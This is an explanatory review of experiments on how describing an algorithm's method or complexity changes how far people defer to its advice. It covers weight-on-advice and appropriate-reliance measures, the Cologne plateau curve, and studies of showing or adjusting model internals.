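# How disclosing an AI system's complexity changes how much people defer to it

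## What does it mean to disclose complexity, and how is deference measured?

Algorithmic advice is a forecast, diagnosis, valuation or other suggestion that a computer system gives to a person who makes the final decision. *Reliance*, or deference, is how far that decision follows the advice. It depends partly on the advice and partly on what the person has heard about the system, such as its method, training, capabilities and error rate. A *disclosure* is any statement of this kind to a user or to someone who oversees the system.

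Suppose two people have to predict next month's sales of a product, and a computer offers both of them the same forecast, 1,000 units. One learns that the computer took the average of the last ten months. The other learns that the forecast came from a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations whose settings it acquired from examples. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, ran almost exactly this comparison. The team worked at the University of Cologne and recruited its participants online, and those participants gave the same numbers a different weight under the two descriptions. (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022), in *The risk of algorithm transparency*, report a set of such experiments in the journal version.)

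If two people know the same things and see the same forecast but follow it to different degrees, at least one of them followed it too much or too little, because the forecast has one best use. We can't tell which person erred without knowing how good the advice was. We also need a measure of deference that separates how much people follow advice from how well they use it.

### What there is to disclose

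"How the system works" covers several things, and experiments that look alike often disclose different ones:

- The type of method, as in the sales example: an average, a formula, a neural network.
- The internals, meaning a model's parts or intermediate results. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI's help. Some of them saw what the AI made of the photographs alone and of the specifications alone, beside its combined verdict.
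- The training, or the data the system draws on. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, told some participants that an algorithm had worked from the estimates of people in an earlier study.
- Measured accuracy. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, told every participant that the source of the advice was 80% accurate.
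- The reasons for one particular answer, or an *explanation*. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, highlighted the words in a hotel review that had pushed a classifier towards calling it genuine or fake.

Explanations differ somewhat from other disclosures because they change from case to case. Telling someone only that a system is a neural network doesn't help them distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Mishra and colleagues make the general point that a cue that never varies gives a person no basis for accepting one piece of advice and overriding the next. But a general description does help with single cases when it lets people predict where the method fails. For example, a planner who knows that a forecast is an average of past sales, and that a promotion starts next week, can work out that the forecast will be too low.

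Disclosures also tend to combine several kinds of information. The participants who heard about the neural network got an explanation of how such networks work and the calculations they would need to reproduce its forecasts. If they then relied on it differently, the cause may have been the name of the method, the mathematics, or both.

Complexity is how many steps, inputs or parameters a model uses, and so how hard it is for a person to follow. Haubitz and colleagues define a simple algorithm as one that a typical user easily understands, such as a short formula, and a complex algorithm as one that a typical user struggles to understand. Complexity is easy to confuse with opacity, which is the degree to which a model's workings are hidden from users or beyond their understanding. Even an average is opaque to someone who knows only that "an algorithm" made the forecast, as was the case for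 one group in the Cologne team's experiment. A complex model, though, can be transparent to anyone willing to do the arithmetic.

Accuracy is also separate from complexity. The sales figures in the experiment varied around a fixed level with no trend, so the best forecast was the plain average of past sales. The neural network, after training on 100,000 similar sales histories, produced the same forecasts. Its added complexity didn't improve accuracy on this task, but it might have on another, so taking "neural network" as a good sign is a guess, but not a foolish one.

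### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists developed the standard design, the *judge-advisor experiment*, to study how people take advice from other people, well before anyone studied reliance on AI (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). A participant (the judge) answers a question alone, sees advice, and then gives a final answer. Tsuchiya and Baba ran a typical version in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). In one task, participants read a short profile of an American from around 1994 and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They rated their confidence, read an AI's prediction with its reasons, and then predicted and rated their confidence again.

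The first answer makes the design useful. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether a person whose final answer matches the advice followed that advice or would have given the same answer anyway.

For numerical answers the usual measure is *weight on advice*, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the final answer covers:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

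If a planner first estimates 800, sees a forecast of 1,000 and settles on 900, they have moved 100 of a possible 200 units, which is a weight of 0.5. Staying at 800 gives a weight of 0, and adopting the forecast of 1,000 gives a weight of 1.

The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Haubitz and colleagues score such cases as 0, although the person may agree with the advice entirely. Values can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the example, a final answer of 1,100 would give 1.5 and one of 700 would give −0.5. Researchers commonly cut such values back to 1 and 0, but Vodrahalli and colleagues allowed values from −5 to 5. Their participants answered on a sliding scale of confidence, and someone who agrees with an adviser can reasonably end up more confident than the adviser was.

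A group mean also doesn't show how individuals responded. A mean of 0.5 may come from everyone moving halfway toward the advice, or from half the group adopting it while the other half ignores it. In experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, with more than 1,100 online participants in total, labeling the advice "AI" or "human" mostly affected whether people changed their answers at all. Those who did change their answers moved about as far under either label.

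The ideal weight to give advice depends on how good the adviser is. Logg and colleagues note that a person who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally average the two opinions, a weight of 0.5, but people move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice. Advice from a better adviser should get a weight above 0.5. In the Cologne team's experiment, the forecasts were as good as possible, so the ideal weight was 1.

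When a question has only two possible answers, a person can't move partway toward the system's answer, so researchers often use the *switch fraction*. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines this as the number of times a person switches to agree with the system, divided by the number of times the two disagreed at first.

To measure the effect of a description, experimenters keep the advice the same and vary only the description. If the neural network forecast 1,040 and the average 1,000, people might follow one more because its number seemed likelier or was closer to their own guess. When the numbers are identical and the descriptions are randomly assigned, any difference beyond sampling error in the weight people give the advice must come from the description. Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph and gave everyone the same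 advice, 163 pounds. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people. Both descriptions were true because the advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, and averaging is a very simple algorithm.

The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice in this experiment was close to correct, and relying on it more nearly always improved people's estimates. The experiment therefore can't show whether the word "algorithm" would have pulled people just as strongly towards a bad estimate, which can only be tested by including some wrong advice.

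### Why more reliance is not better reliance

*Discernment* is the ability to follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. People can lack it even when their average reliance looks sensible. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products. They could see an algorithm's predictions, and for some products they also had valuable information of their own. They tended to give the algorithm the same weight across products, so they relied on it too much when their own information was valuable and too little when it wasn't. An average over all the products would hide both errors.

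For two-option questions the consequences fit in one line. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *x* the rate at which people follow its right advice and *y* the rate at which they reject its wrong advice. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so

$$\text{team accuracy} = a \cdot x + (1 - a) \cdot y$$

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on this identity, rewritten here in rates. Correct final decisions are the cases where people follow right advice plus those where they override wrong advice. *Under-reliance* is rejecting right advice, at a rate of 1 − *x*, and *over-reliance* is following wrong advice, at a rate of 1 − *y*.

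Now imagine a disclosure that makes people more deferential. It raises *x* from 0.7 to 0.8 and lowers *y* from 0.5 to 0.4.

| | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy before | 69% | 58% |
| Team accuracy after | 78% | 56% |
| Change | +9 points | −2 points |

People behave identically in the two columns. Before the disclosure they followed 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice; afterwards they followed 80% and 60%. The gap is 20 points both times, so they have become no better at telling right advice from wrong. They follow more of both, which helps when most of the advice is right. Because *x* rises here by as much as *y* falls, the disclosure breaks even when the AI is right half the time. If a disclosure made people follow 5 points more of the right advice and 15 points more of the wrong advice, it would help only if the AI were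 right more than 75% of the time.

Accuracy varies with the case, so a system that is right 95% of the time overall can be right only 40% of the time on some unusual class of cases. Those are the cases for which people most want a human check.

In the left-hand column, the team gains nine points but still finishes at 78%, far below the 95% that the AI would score alone. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong should never expect to beat an AI that does better than chance. They also show that if the AI is right 95% of the time, anyone who follows less than 90% of its advice will do worse than the AI, however well they choose what to override.

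They also illustrate the opposite point, that accuracy can vary while the amount of reliance stays the same. In their example, an AI is right on seven of ten decisions, and a person follows its advice seven times. If the person overrides the AI's three mistakes, accuracy is 100%. If all three overrides fall on good advice, it is 40%. A person who overrides at random can expect 58%.

A rise in team accuracy after a disclosure is therefore weak evidence of better judgement. In the used-car experiment, where the AI was right 75% of the time, seeing the separate assessments led people to follow the advice more often whether or not it was correct. Mishra and colleagues say that team accuracy cannot distinguish greater deference from a real ability to tell good advice from bad.

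### Two measures of appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* is reliance that goes with discernment. The rates *x* and *y* come close to measuring it, but they mix in the cases where the person agreed with the AI from the start. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first, and report two numbers:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switches to the right advice}}{\text{cases where the first answer is wrong and the advice right}}$$

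$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases where the first answer is right and the advice wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a person with perfect discernment scores 1 on each. A disclosure that only makes people more deferential raises the first and lowers the second.

The difference from *x* can be large. Take 100 cases in which the AI is right. Suppose a person gets 60 of them right unaided, keeps those answers, and switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the other 40. Then *x* is 0.72, which looks respectable, while relative AI reliance is only 0.30: in most of the cases where the person needed the advice, they turned it down. More generally, if people never abandon an answer that the AI confirms, and a share *p* of their first answers is right, then *x* equals *p* + (1 − *p*)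 times relative AI reliance, and *y* equals *p* times relative self-reliance. (The share *p* may differ between the cases where the AI is right and those where it is wrong.)

Both measures require people to give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice. People may then anchor on that answer, and in much real work the advice is on the screen from the beginning, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. Researchers have mostly accepted these drawbacks. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 collected a first answer, at least in part. Only 10 reported relative AI reliance, and 20 used novices, mostly crowd workers, so the findings may not apply to specialists.

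The mix of right and wrong advice also matters. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that was right on 86% of hotel reviews, but they chose the 16 reviews each participant saw so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. This is a sensible way to collect enough errors to study, but it makes team accuracy in such an experiment a poor guide to team accuracy in use. The two relative measures carry over better, provided people don't notice the extra errors and grow warier.

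### Aversion, appreciation and stated trust

Whether increasing deference helps also depends on how much people already defer, and the evidence on that is mixed. The term *algorithm aversion*, meaning the tendency to under-use algorithmic advice, comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. They found that people became less willing to choose an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even over a human forecaster who did worse. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the paper's control groups, who had not seen the algorithm err, chose it more often than the human. They therefore object to the common practice of citing the paper as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general.

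Logg and colleagues call the opposite tendency *algorithm appreciation*, meaning that people give advice more weight because it is labeled "algorithm", as with the photograph. In *Algorithmic versus Human Advice*, You, Yang and Li (2022) also largely found appreciation across five experiments, though the effect varied with whether and how they presented the adviser's past performance. But in Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and this reduced their accuracy.

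Deference also depends on the task. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often for "AI" advice when dating paintings, recognising cities or guessing incomes, and more often for "human" advice when spotting sarcasm. This matched their beliefs about who was better at each task. For example, 80% thought the average person would beat an AI at spotting sarcasm. These beliefs about particular tasks, which a disclosure can change, probably explain more than a general preference for or against algorithms.

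Many researchers take the simpler approach of asking people how much they trust a system, usually with a questionnaire. This measures an attitude, which can differ from behaviour. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, someone may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available. In their study, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9% when words were highlighted, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, with no significant change in relative self-reliance. Trust ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so researchers using only a questionnaire would have missed the change in reliance.

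## Does learning how complex an algorithm is change how far people follow it?

The Cologne experiments grew out of a project for a maker of large equipment. The researchers had built the company a tool that recommends which spare parts to stock, and the company showed its planners how the tool worked, expecting them to follow its recommendations more closely. Planners in more than 80 country organizations now use the tool and say they like the transparency, but nobody had measured whether the transparency makes them follow the recommendations more often.

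Haubitz and colleagues first studied students in an operations management class. Of the 450 who answered a survey, about 94% wanted algorithmic advice for managerial tasks, and about as many wanted to know how the algorithm worked. In the same class, 541 students then chose parts for a bicycle repair kit with a weight limit. Each repair would need one of 15 parts, and students saw each part's weight and the probability that it would be needed. An algorithm used a simple rule to recommend a selection. It ranked the parts by probability per unit of weight, then added them from the top until the kit was full. This rule is *greedy*, meaning it takes the best-looking item at each step and never undoes a choice. Greedy rules don't always find the best selection, but this one did in all 15 rounds.

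Everyone saw the same recommendations, and 238 of the students also read a detailed explanation of the rule. Students without the explanation adopted the recommended kit in full 76.9% of the time. Those who read it did so 7.6 percentage points less often, and they also rated the algorithm lower for technical competence (5.3 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale) and reliability (4.6 against 5.0).

Some of this caution was reasonable. Operations management students are more likely than most people to know that greedy rules can miss the best answer, and knowing this is a reason to look for a better one. In this experiment there was no better answer to find, so looking could only do harm.

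Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2020), in *Keep It Mystic?*, found the same pattern in a forecasting task. People who read an explanation of a simple but optimal algorithm understood it better, valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts. But both algorithms were simple. If the method's simplicity put people off, explaining a complicated method might do no harm.

### One set of forecasts, three descriptions

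Haubitz and colleagues tested this in May 2020 with 509 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of ten products, participants saw a line chart of sales over ten periods and forecast demand in the eleventh. They then saw an algorithm's forecasts, which were the same for everyone, and could revise their own. One group learned only that an algorithm had made the forecasts, another that it had averaged the ten periods, and the third that it was a neural network.

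| | No description | "Average" | "Neural network" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Decisions that ignored the advice | 23% | 42% | 20% |
| Decisions that adopted it in full | 19% | 17% | 28% |
| Average error of final forecasts (units) | 111 | 135 | 107 |
| "I understood how the algorithm derived its recommendations" (1–7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| "The recommendations will be valuable" (1–7) | 5.57 | 4.90 | 5.47 |

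The error is the distance between a person's final forecast and the product's true average demand, which the researchers knew because they had generated the sales figures. The algorithm's own error was 66 rather than zero because even the best estimate from only ten periods of sales will be somewhat off. All three groups would have done much better by copying the algorithm's advice.

Telling people that the algorithm was an average reduced the weight they put on its advice by 13 points and raised their error by 21% (p < 0.001 for both). Telling them it was a neural network increased the weight by 6 points, but the evidence for this effect is weaker (p = 0.019). Their error also fell slightly, which could easily be due to chance.

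Most of the drop came from people who rejected the advice outright. The share of decisions that ignored it rose from 23% to 42%, while the share that adopted it in full hardly changed. So this description mainly affected whether people used the advice at all, much as the labels "AI" and "human" did in the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues. For the neural network, the main change was that more people adopted the forecast in full.

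The people who heard about the average understood the algorithm best but used it least. They also expected less from it, and this lower opinion accounted for an estimated 5 of the 13 points by which reliance dropped, or about two fifths. For the neural network, people gave the advice more weight even though their opinion of it didn't rise.

### The plateau curve

After their final forecasts, the two groups that had read a description of the algorithm rated its complexity for the task from 1 (much less complex than appropriate) through 4 (appropriate) to 7 (much more complex than appropriate). People found the averaging algorithm somewhat too simple (3.02) and the neural network slightly too complex (4.55).

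Haubitz and colleagues then looked at how the weight on advice varied with these ratings, using a piecewise regression that fits two straight lines to the data and estimates where they meet. The lines met at a rating of 4. Below 4, each step toward "appropriate" went with 15 more points of weight on advice, so someone who rated the method 1 would give its advice about 45 points less weight than someone who rated it 4. Above 4, the slope was 1.4 points per step, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

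People rely less on a method the more they think it is too simple, but their reliance stays level as they come to think it too complex. The researchers call this pattern the *plateau curve*.

The slope above 4 was not significant, but that could mean only that the experiment was too small to detect one. The published p-value (0.395) implies that the slope probably lies between −2 and +5 points per step. Even at −2, someone who thought a method far too complex would give its advice only about 6 points less weight than someone who thought it appropriate, which is small compared with the 45-point difference below 4.

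Once Haubitz and colleagues included the ratings in the regression, it also no longer mattered whether a person had read about an average or a neural network. In their April 2021 discussion paper, they still concluded that an algorithm's complexity determines whether transparency raises or lowers reliance. They then ran a second experiment, and in the 2022 journal version they concluded instead that the effect depends on whether the user thinks the complexity suits the task.

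In the second experiment, in September 2021, about 500 participants learned at the start that demand for each product fluctuated randomly around a constant level. An average is the obvious method for such demand. The complex alternative was a linear regression, which fits a trend line to past sales and tests whether the trend is statistically significant. This is no help when demand has no trend, so the researchers expected the descriptions to matter less. The differences between groups disappeared. Participants gave the advice similar weight, and the final errors were 118 with no description and 121 for the average. The plateau curve appeared again among individuals, with the same turning point at 4.

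The same sentence about an average reduced reliance by 13 points in one experiment and by roughly nothing in the other, and the main difference was what people knew about demand. This suggests that participants in the first experiment may have reasoned well about the algorithm from a mistaken belief about the data. They had only a chart of ten points to go on, and Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, reviews evidence that people see patterns in random fluctuations and project them into the future. Someone who thought they saw sales climbing would conclude that an average must come out too low, and they'd be right if the climb were real.

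If that's what happened, telling people about the task may do more good than hiding the method. But in the second experiment, people who heard nothing about the algorithm rated their understanding of it at 5.05, compared with 3.65 in the first. Perhaps many of them guessed that it took an average, since they now knew that an average would work. They would then have resembled the group that read about the average, which would partly explain why the gap closed.

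### How strong is the evidence for the curve?

The biggest weakness is that people rated the algorithm after deciding how far to follow it. Someone who had just ignored ten forecasts may have called the method too simple as a way to justify ignoring them. It's also possible that people who are confident in their own forecasting look down on averages and discount any advice they get. Nobody asked the group without a description about complexity, because they had nothing to rate, so we don't know how much weight the people who found the average too simple would have given to forecasts without a description.

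The ratings accounted for the effect of the descriptions, but this doesn't help much either. The same result would appear if hearing about an average made people think the method too simple and so rely on it less, or if the ratings partly recorded decisions people had already made.

The second experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed how suitable an average looked instead of only asking about it, and the effect of the description changed as the theory predicts. The comparison between the two experiments is fairly clean for the average, since its description stayed the same and only the information about demand was new. It still isn't a randomized comparison, because the experiments ran 16 months apart with different people. The complex algorithm, however, changed from a neural network to a linear regression, so we can't tell whether its 6-point gain vanished because people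 knew more about demand or because a linear regression impresses them less.

It's also unclear which part of the neural-network description produced that gain. Participants may have responded to the name, the mathematics, or the length of the text and the care it suggested, since the average took only one sentence and a worked formula to explain. The network had also learned from 100,000 similar sales histories, while the average used ten numbers, so participants may have followed the network because it had more evidence behind it rather than because it was more complex.

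More importantly, the advice was always good, so these experiments can't show over-reliance, any more than the one with the photograph could. Haubitz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that later research study lower-quality advice and people who have information of their own. They say managers needn't worry about revealing complex methods, even ones that users don't fully understand. The experiments support this if the goal is for people to use good advice more, but not if users are also supposed to notice when the advice is bad.

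The results of the first experiment come from the most careful 39% of recruits. Of the 1,322 people who agreed to participate, 176 left before the comprehension questions and 626 failed to answer them correctly on the first attempt. This doesn't bias the comparison between descriptions, because people read the descriptions after the questions, and only 11 dropped out after passing. But people who skim would probably react less to a description, if they read it at all.

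The stakes were low as well. Participants earned 50 cents plus up to 10 cents per product, so coming 10 percentage points closer to actual demand on one product was worth a cent. I don't expect the exact percentages to carry over to planners whose bonus depends on the forecast. The drop for the average seems more likely to carry over, because it's large and because the student experiment and *Keep It Mystic?* found effects in the same direction.

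### When a longer description raised reliance

No other group seems to have repeated the comparison between the average and the neural network. The property-price experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) compared simpler and more complex models, but they also varied whether people could see inside the models. Other later experiments disclose how an algorithm works without varying its complexity.

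One of these, *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking* (Pinzger, 2025), appears to contradict the Cologne results. Participants played the head of a toy company and had to choose a demand forecast for a new product. A product manager predicted 70,000 units, and a data scientist using an algorithm predicted 50,000. Participants chose a number, then reported how much weight they had given each source on two sliders that had to add up to 100%.

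In the first experiment, some participants read only that the algorithm drew on several kinds of data. Others also read how it classified social-media posts and news articles as positive or negative, and how its developer had used one set of data to build the model and another to check it. They spent about a minute longer reading, but the extra information had no detectable effect on how much weight they gave the algorithm. Among the 196 participants who passed the attention checks, those who read it gave the algorithm a weight of 56.8%, compared with 55.7% for those who didn't. More than half of the 196 set the sliders to exactly 50:50.

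Pinzger also tried to put people into an analytic or an intuitive frame of mind with a word puzzle, but this mostly failed. Narrowing the sample to the 132 people who finished in 10 to 18 minutes widened the gap to 4 points, which Pinzger calls "slightly significant". The p-value is about 0.15, so the gap isn't significant by the usual standard, and choosing a subgroup after seeing the main result weakens the evidence further.

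The second experiment dropped the puzzle, used forecasts for four regions and divided 90 people into groups given low, medium or detailed information. The low group was told only that the data scientist had built and used an algorithm. The medium group read a short account of how it worked, and the detailed group read the same account with examples and repetition. The average weights were 47% in the low group, 60% in the medium group and 59% in the detailed group. Weights calculated from the forecasts people actually chose were almost the same, at 47%, 59% and 59%.

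Pinzger suggests that reliance may rise with information up to an optimum and then fall as people become overloaded. The data show only the rise. The difference between medium and detailed information was 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance, and it disappears when the weights come from actual decisions. The size of the rise is also uncertain. With about 30 people per group, the true difference between low and medium information could plausibly be anything from 3 to 23 points.

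I suspect the comparison groups explain much of why one experiment found no effect and the other found a gain of 12 points. In the first experiment, even the people who got the shorter text knew that the algorithm combined several kinds of data. In the second, the low group didn't know this. If the useful information is what goes into the algorithm, everyone in the first experiment already had it.

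This also helps explain why explaining the algorithm led Pinzger's participants to give it more weight and the Cologne participants to give it less. In the Cologne experiment, the algorithm used the same ten sales figures that participants had, so the description told them only what it did with those figures. Pinzger's participants learned that the algorithm had processed social-media posts and news that they hadn't seen. That would be a good reason to defer to it even if its method were very simple, such as counting positive and negative words.

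The two results also conflict less than they seem to. Pinzger described an elaborate algorithm, so the fair comparison is with the neural network, which people also gave more weight. Neither of Pinzger's experiments included a method that people were likely to find too simple, the only kind that people gave less weight in the Cologne team's study.

The studies also measure deference differently, so Pinzger's 47% weight and the 49% in Cologne aren't directly comparable. Pinzger's participants made no forecast of their own before seeing the advice, and the 47% measures how they split their attention between the algorithm and a human expert. The 49% measures how far people moved from their own first answer toward the advice. Pinzger's toy company was also fictional, with no true demand to compare forecasts with, so we can't tell from the results whether people who deferred more made better decisions.

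### Showing the model or handing over the controls

The Cologne and Pinzger experiments explained a method in words, but a developer can also show people the model itself or let them change its output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared these two options. The study sought to replicate a 2018 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its predictions, even slightly.

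The 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from six facts, such as the temperature and the time of day, and could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. All learned that the model was off by 80 bicycles on average. About half also saw six charts, one for each fact, that showed how the model's prediction rose or fell with it. The model adds up the six effects, so the charts fully show how it makes a prediction.

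Before starting, participants in two of the three adjustment conditions had to choose between using the model for all 20 predictions and working alone. Of those who had to accept its predictions unchanged, 51.1% chose the model, compared with 73.9% of those who could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. The charts made much less difference. The model was chosen by 63.9% of participants who saw them and 60.2% of those who didn't.

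That comparison can't rule out a moderate effect. With 180 people making the choice, the results are compatible with anything from a 10-point loss to an 18-point gain from showing the model. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. Still, letting people adjust the model had a clear effect in the same sample, so showing it probably matters less, at least for this decision.

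The result also fits the plateau curve but doesn't test it. Six charts are easy to follow, but few people would think them too crude to predict bicycle rentals. Everyone also knew the model's average error, so they had less need to judge its quality from its method.

People were more accurate when they could adjust the model's predictions, mainly because this got them to use the model. Their average error was 128 bicycles when they had to use its predictions unchanged or not at all, 110 when they could make limited changes and 100 when they could change them freely. The model's own average error was lower, at 80. Some people could still improve on its predictions after seeing them. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had seen its predictions.

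In Feddersen's own experiment at the University of Kiel, participants reviewed 14-day sales forecasts for three food products, based on real data from Walmart. The model builds each forecast by adding a general sales level, a weekly pattern, a yearly pattern and the effects of events such as holidays. One group saw only the finished forecast, a second also saw these components, and a third could change the components as well as the forecast.

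Deference here means leaving the forecast unchanged. Feddersen divided the total size of people's changes by the total size of the changes that would have made the forecast perfect.

| | Forecast only | Components visible | Components adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that people changed | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Size of changes, relative to perfect correction | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Final error, relative to the model's | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
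| Satisfaction score | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

People who saw the forecast's components made smaller changes overall, so on this task showing how a forecast came about increased deference, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy. In all three groups, people's changes made the forecasts 5–8% worse on average. People who could adjust the components left more forecasts untouched than anyone else, but their changes tended to be large and varied widely in quality. A small change to the weekly pattern affects many days at once.

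Self-rated understanding was lowest among people who could adjust the components and highest among those who had seen no explanation. In the first Cologne experiment, by contrast, every description raised self-rated understanding. An average is easy to understand fully, but seeing four interacting components may mostly make people aware of how much they don't know. That could have intimidated them, making them more cautious about changing the forecast and so more deferential to it.

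These figures may make the group without explanations look less deferential than it should, for two reasons. Feddersen posted the three versions as separate tasks on Mechanical Turk, and the version without explanations was quicker and so paid more per hour. More experienced workers may have picked it, and they may also have noticed that the bonus rewarded improvements without penalizing mistakes. People who saw only the forecast may also have felt that the task required them to change it.

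The separate assessments in the used-car experiment also made people defer more without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Mishra and colleagues found that the share of appropriate decisions rose from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 66.9% with both separate assessments and explanations.

Feddersen's results for individual products do weakly suggest that people could tell which forecasts needed changing. On average, people's changes improved the forecasts only where the model was doing worse than a basic smoothing method that gives recent sales more weight. The clearest case was a product whose forecast was too low on the chart, which people could see from past sales without looking at the model's components.

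## Does seeing inside a model help people catch its mistakes?

An experiment can test this only if the model makes mistakes that an ordinary person could notice. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and four colleagues at Microsoft Research included such mistakes in their experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (final version 2021). Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited on Mechanical Turk estimated what flats on New York's Upper West Side had sold for.

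Most participants had help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each fact about a flat by a fixed amount and adds up the results. The short version used two facts:

$$\text{price in dollars} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

A longer version of the model also used the bedrooms, total rooms, maintenance fee, days on the market, and distances to the subway and a school. Some participants saw the model's weight for each fact, while others saw only its prediction. The researchers fitted the models and picked the flats so that, with one exception, both versions predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000. Every participant saw all eight facts about each flat, whichever version they had. Any difference in behavior between the groups therefore came from how the model was presented.

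In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten flats and learned after each one what it had sold for. They then priced twelve new flats. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own price. (A fifth of them had no model and only gave a price.) The first ten of these flats were ordinary, and the average results for them, in thousands of dollars, were as follows:

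| | Visible, two facts | Visible, eight facts | Hidden, two facts | Hidden, eight facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | 132 | 261 | 206 | 239 |
| Distance between own price and the model's | 155 | 164 | 144 | 151 |
| Error of own price | 233 | 248 | 232 | 234 |

People who saw the inside of the two-fact model were much better at guessing its predictions, so they understood it, but they didn't follow it any more closely. They reported more confidence in it than people with the hidden eight-fact model did, but only by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and the difference disappeared in the second experiment.

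People would have made more accurate estimates if they had followed the model more closely. Its predictions for these ten flats were off by about $180,000 on average, a smaller error than any group's. People without a model were off by $331,000.

The number of facts made little difference to reliance either, so these results show no sign of the penalty for simplicity seen in the plateau curve. However, participants had already watched the model price ten flats, so they had less reason to judge it by its method.

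### Three bathrooms in a small flat

The last flat had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The rule above prices it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 is for the second and third bathrooms. The researchers invented this flat, so it has no true price, but it's hard to imagine a buyer paying that much for the extra bathrooms.

Participants saw a predicted price of $1.5 million for the flat. The two groups with a visible model priced it at $1.48 million and $1.38 million on average, and the two with a hidden model at $1.36 million and $1.25 million. On average, people who could see how the model worked priced the flat roughly $70,000 below its prediction, while those who couldn't priced it nearly $200,000 below (p = 0.003 for the difference).

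If the extra bathrooms really add little value, neither correction was big enough, because the same rule gives $816,000 for a flat of this size with one bathroom. Hiding the model helped people catch the mistake, but they still weren't good at it.

The eleventh flat was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom flat that had sold for $649,000. The model that used two facts about each flat predicted $1.19 million, and the model that used eight predicted $1.10 million. People with no model estimated the price most accurately, people who couldn't see inside their model did worse, and people who could see inside it did worst. On ordinary flats, having a model had reduced people's errors by more than a quarter.

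New York prices are unfamiliar to most Americans, which might have made participants unusually dependent on the model. The second experiment therefore repeated the test with 750 new people and all prices divided by ten. The results were nearly the same. The model predicted about $150,000 for the three-bathroom flat. People who could see inside the model estimated about $141,000, and those who couldn't estimated about $127,000.

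These results come from many participants but very few model mistakes, all of which involved overvaluing bathrooms. Participants also earned a flat fee regardless of their accuracy. Seeing inside the model might do less harm with other kinds of error, or when people have more reason to look for errors.

### Anchoring or overload?

The researchers had expected that seeing the internals would help people catch errors, and they proposed two reasons why it hadn't.

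One possible explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, participants set their own price while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. People who understood the two-fact model guessed correctly that it would give the three-bathroom flat a very high price, so they had a very high number in front of them. People with a hidden model guessed lower, apparently because they assumed it would account for the odd layout, and this lower guess may have pulled their own price down.

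The other explanation is *information overload*. Someone reading a table of amounts has less attention left for the flat itself, and may not notice that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom.

In the third experiment, about 1,000 participants priced all twelve flats before they heard about any model. They then saw each flat again, with their own first price and the model's prediction, and could revise their price. This time people with a visible model corrected the large errors as well as people with a hidden one. Both explanations predict this, because participants now had their own first price in view and had already looked at each flat without distraction.

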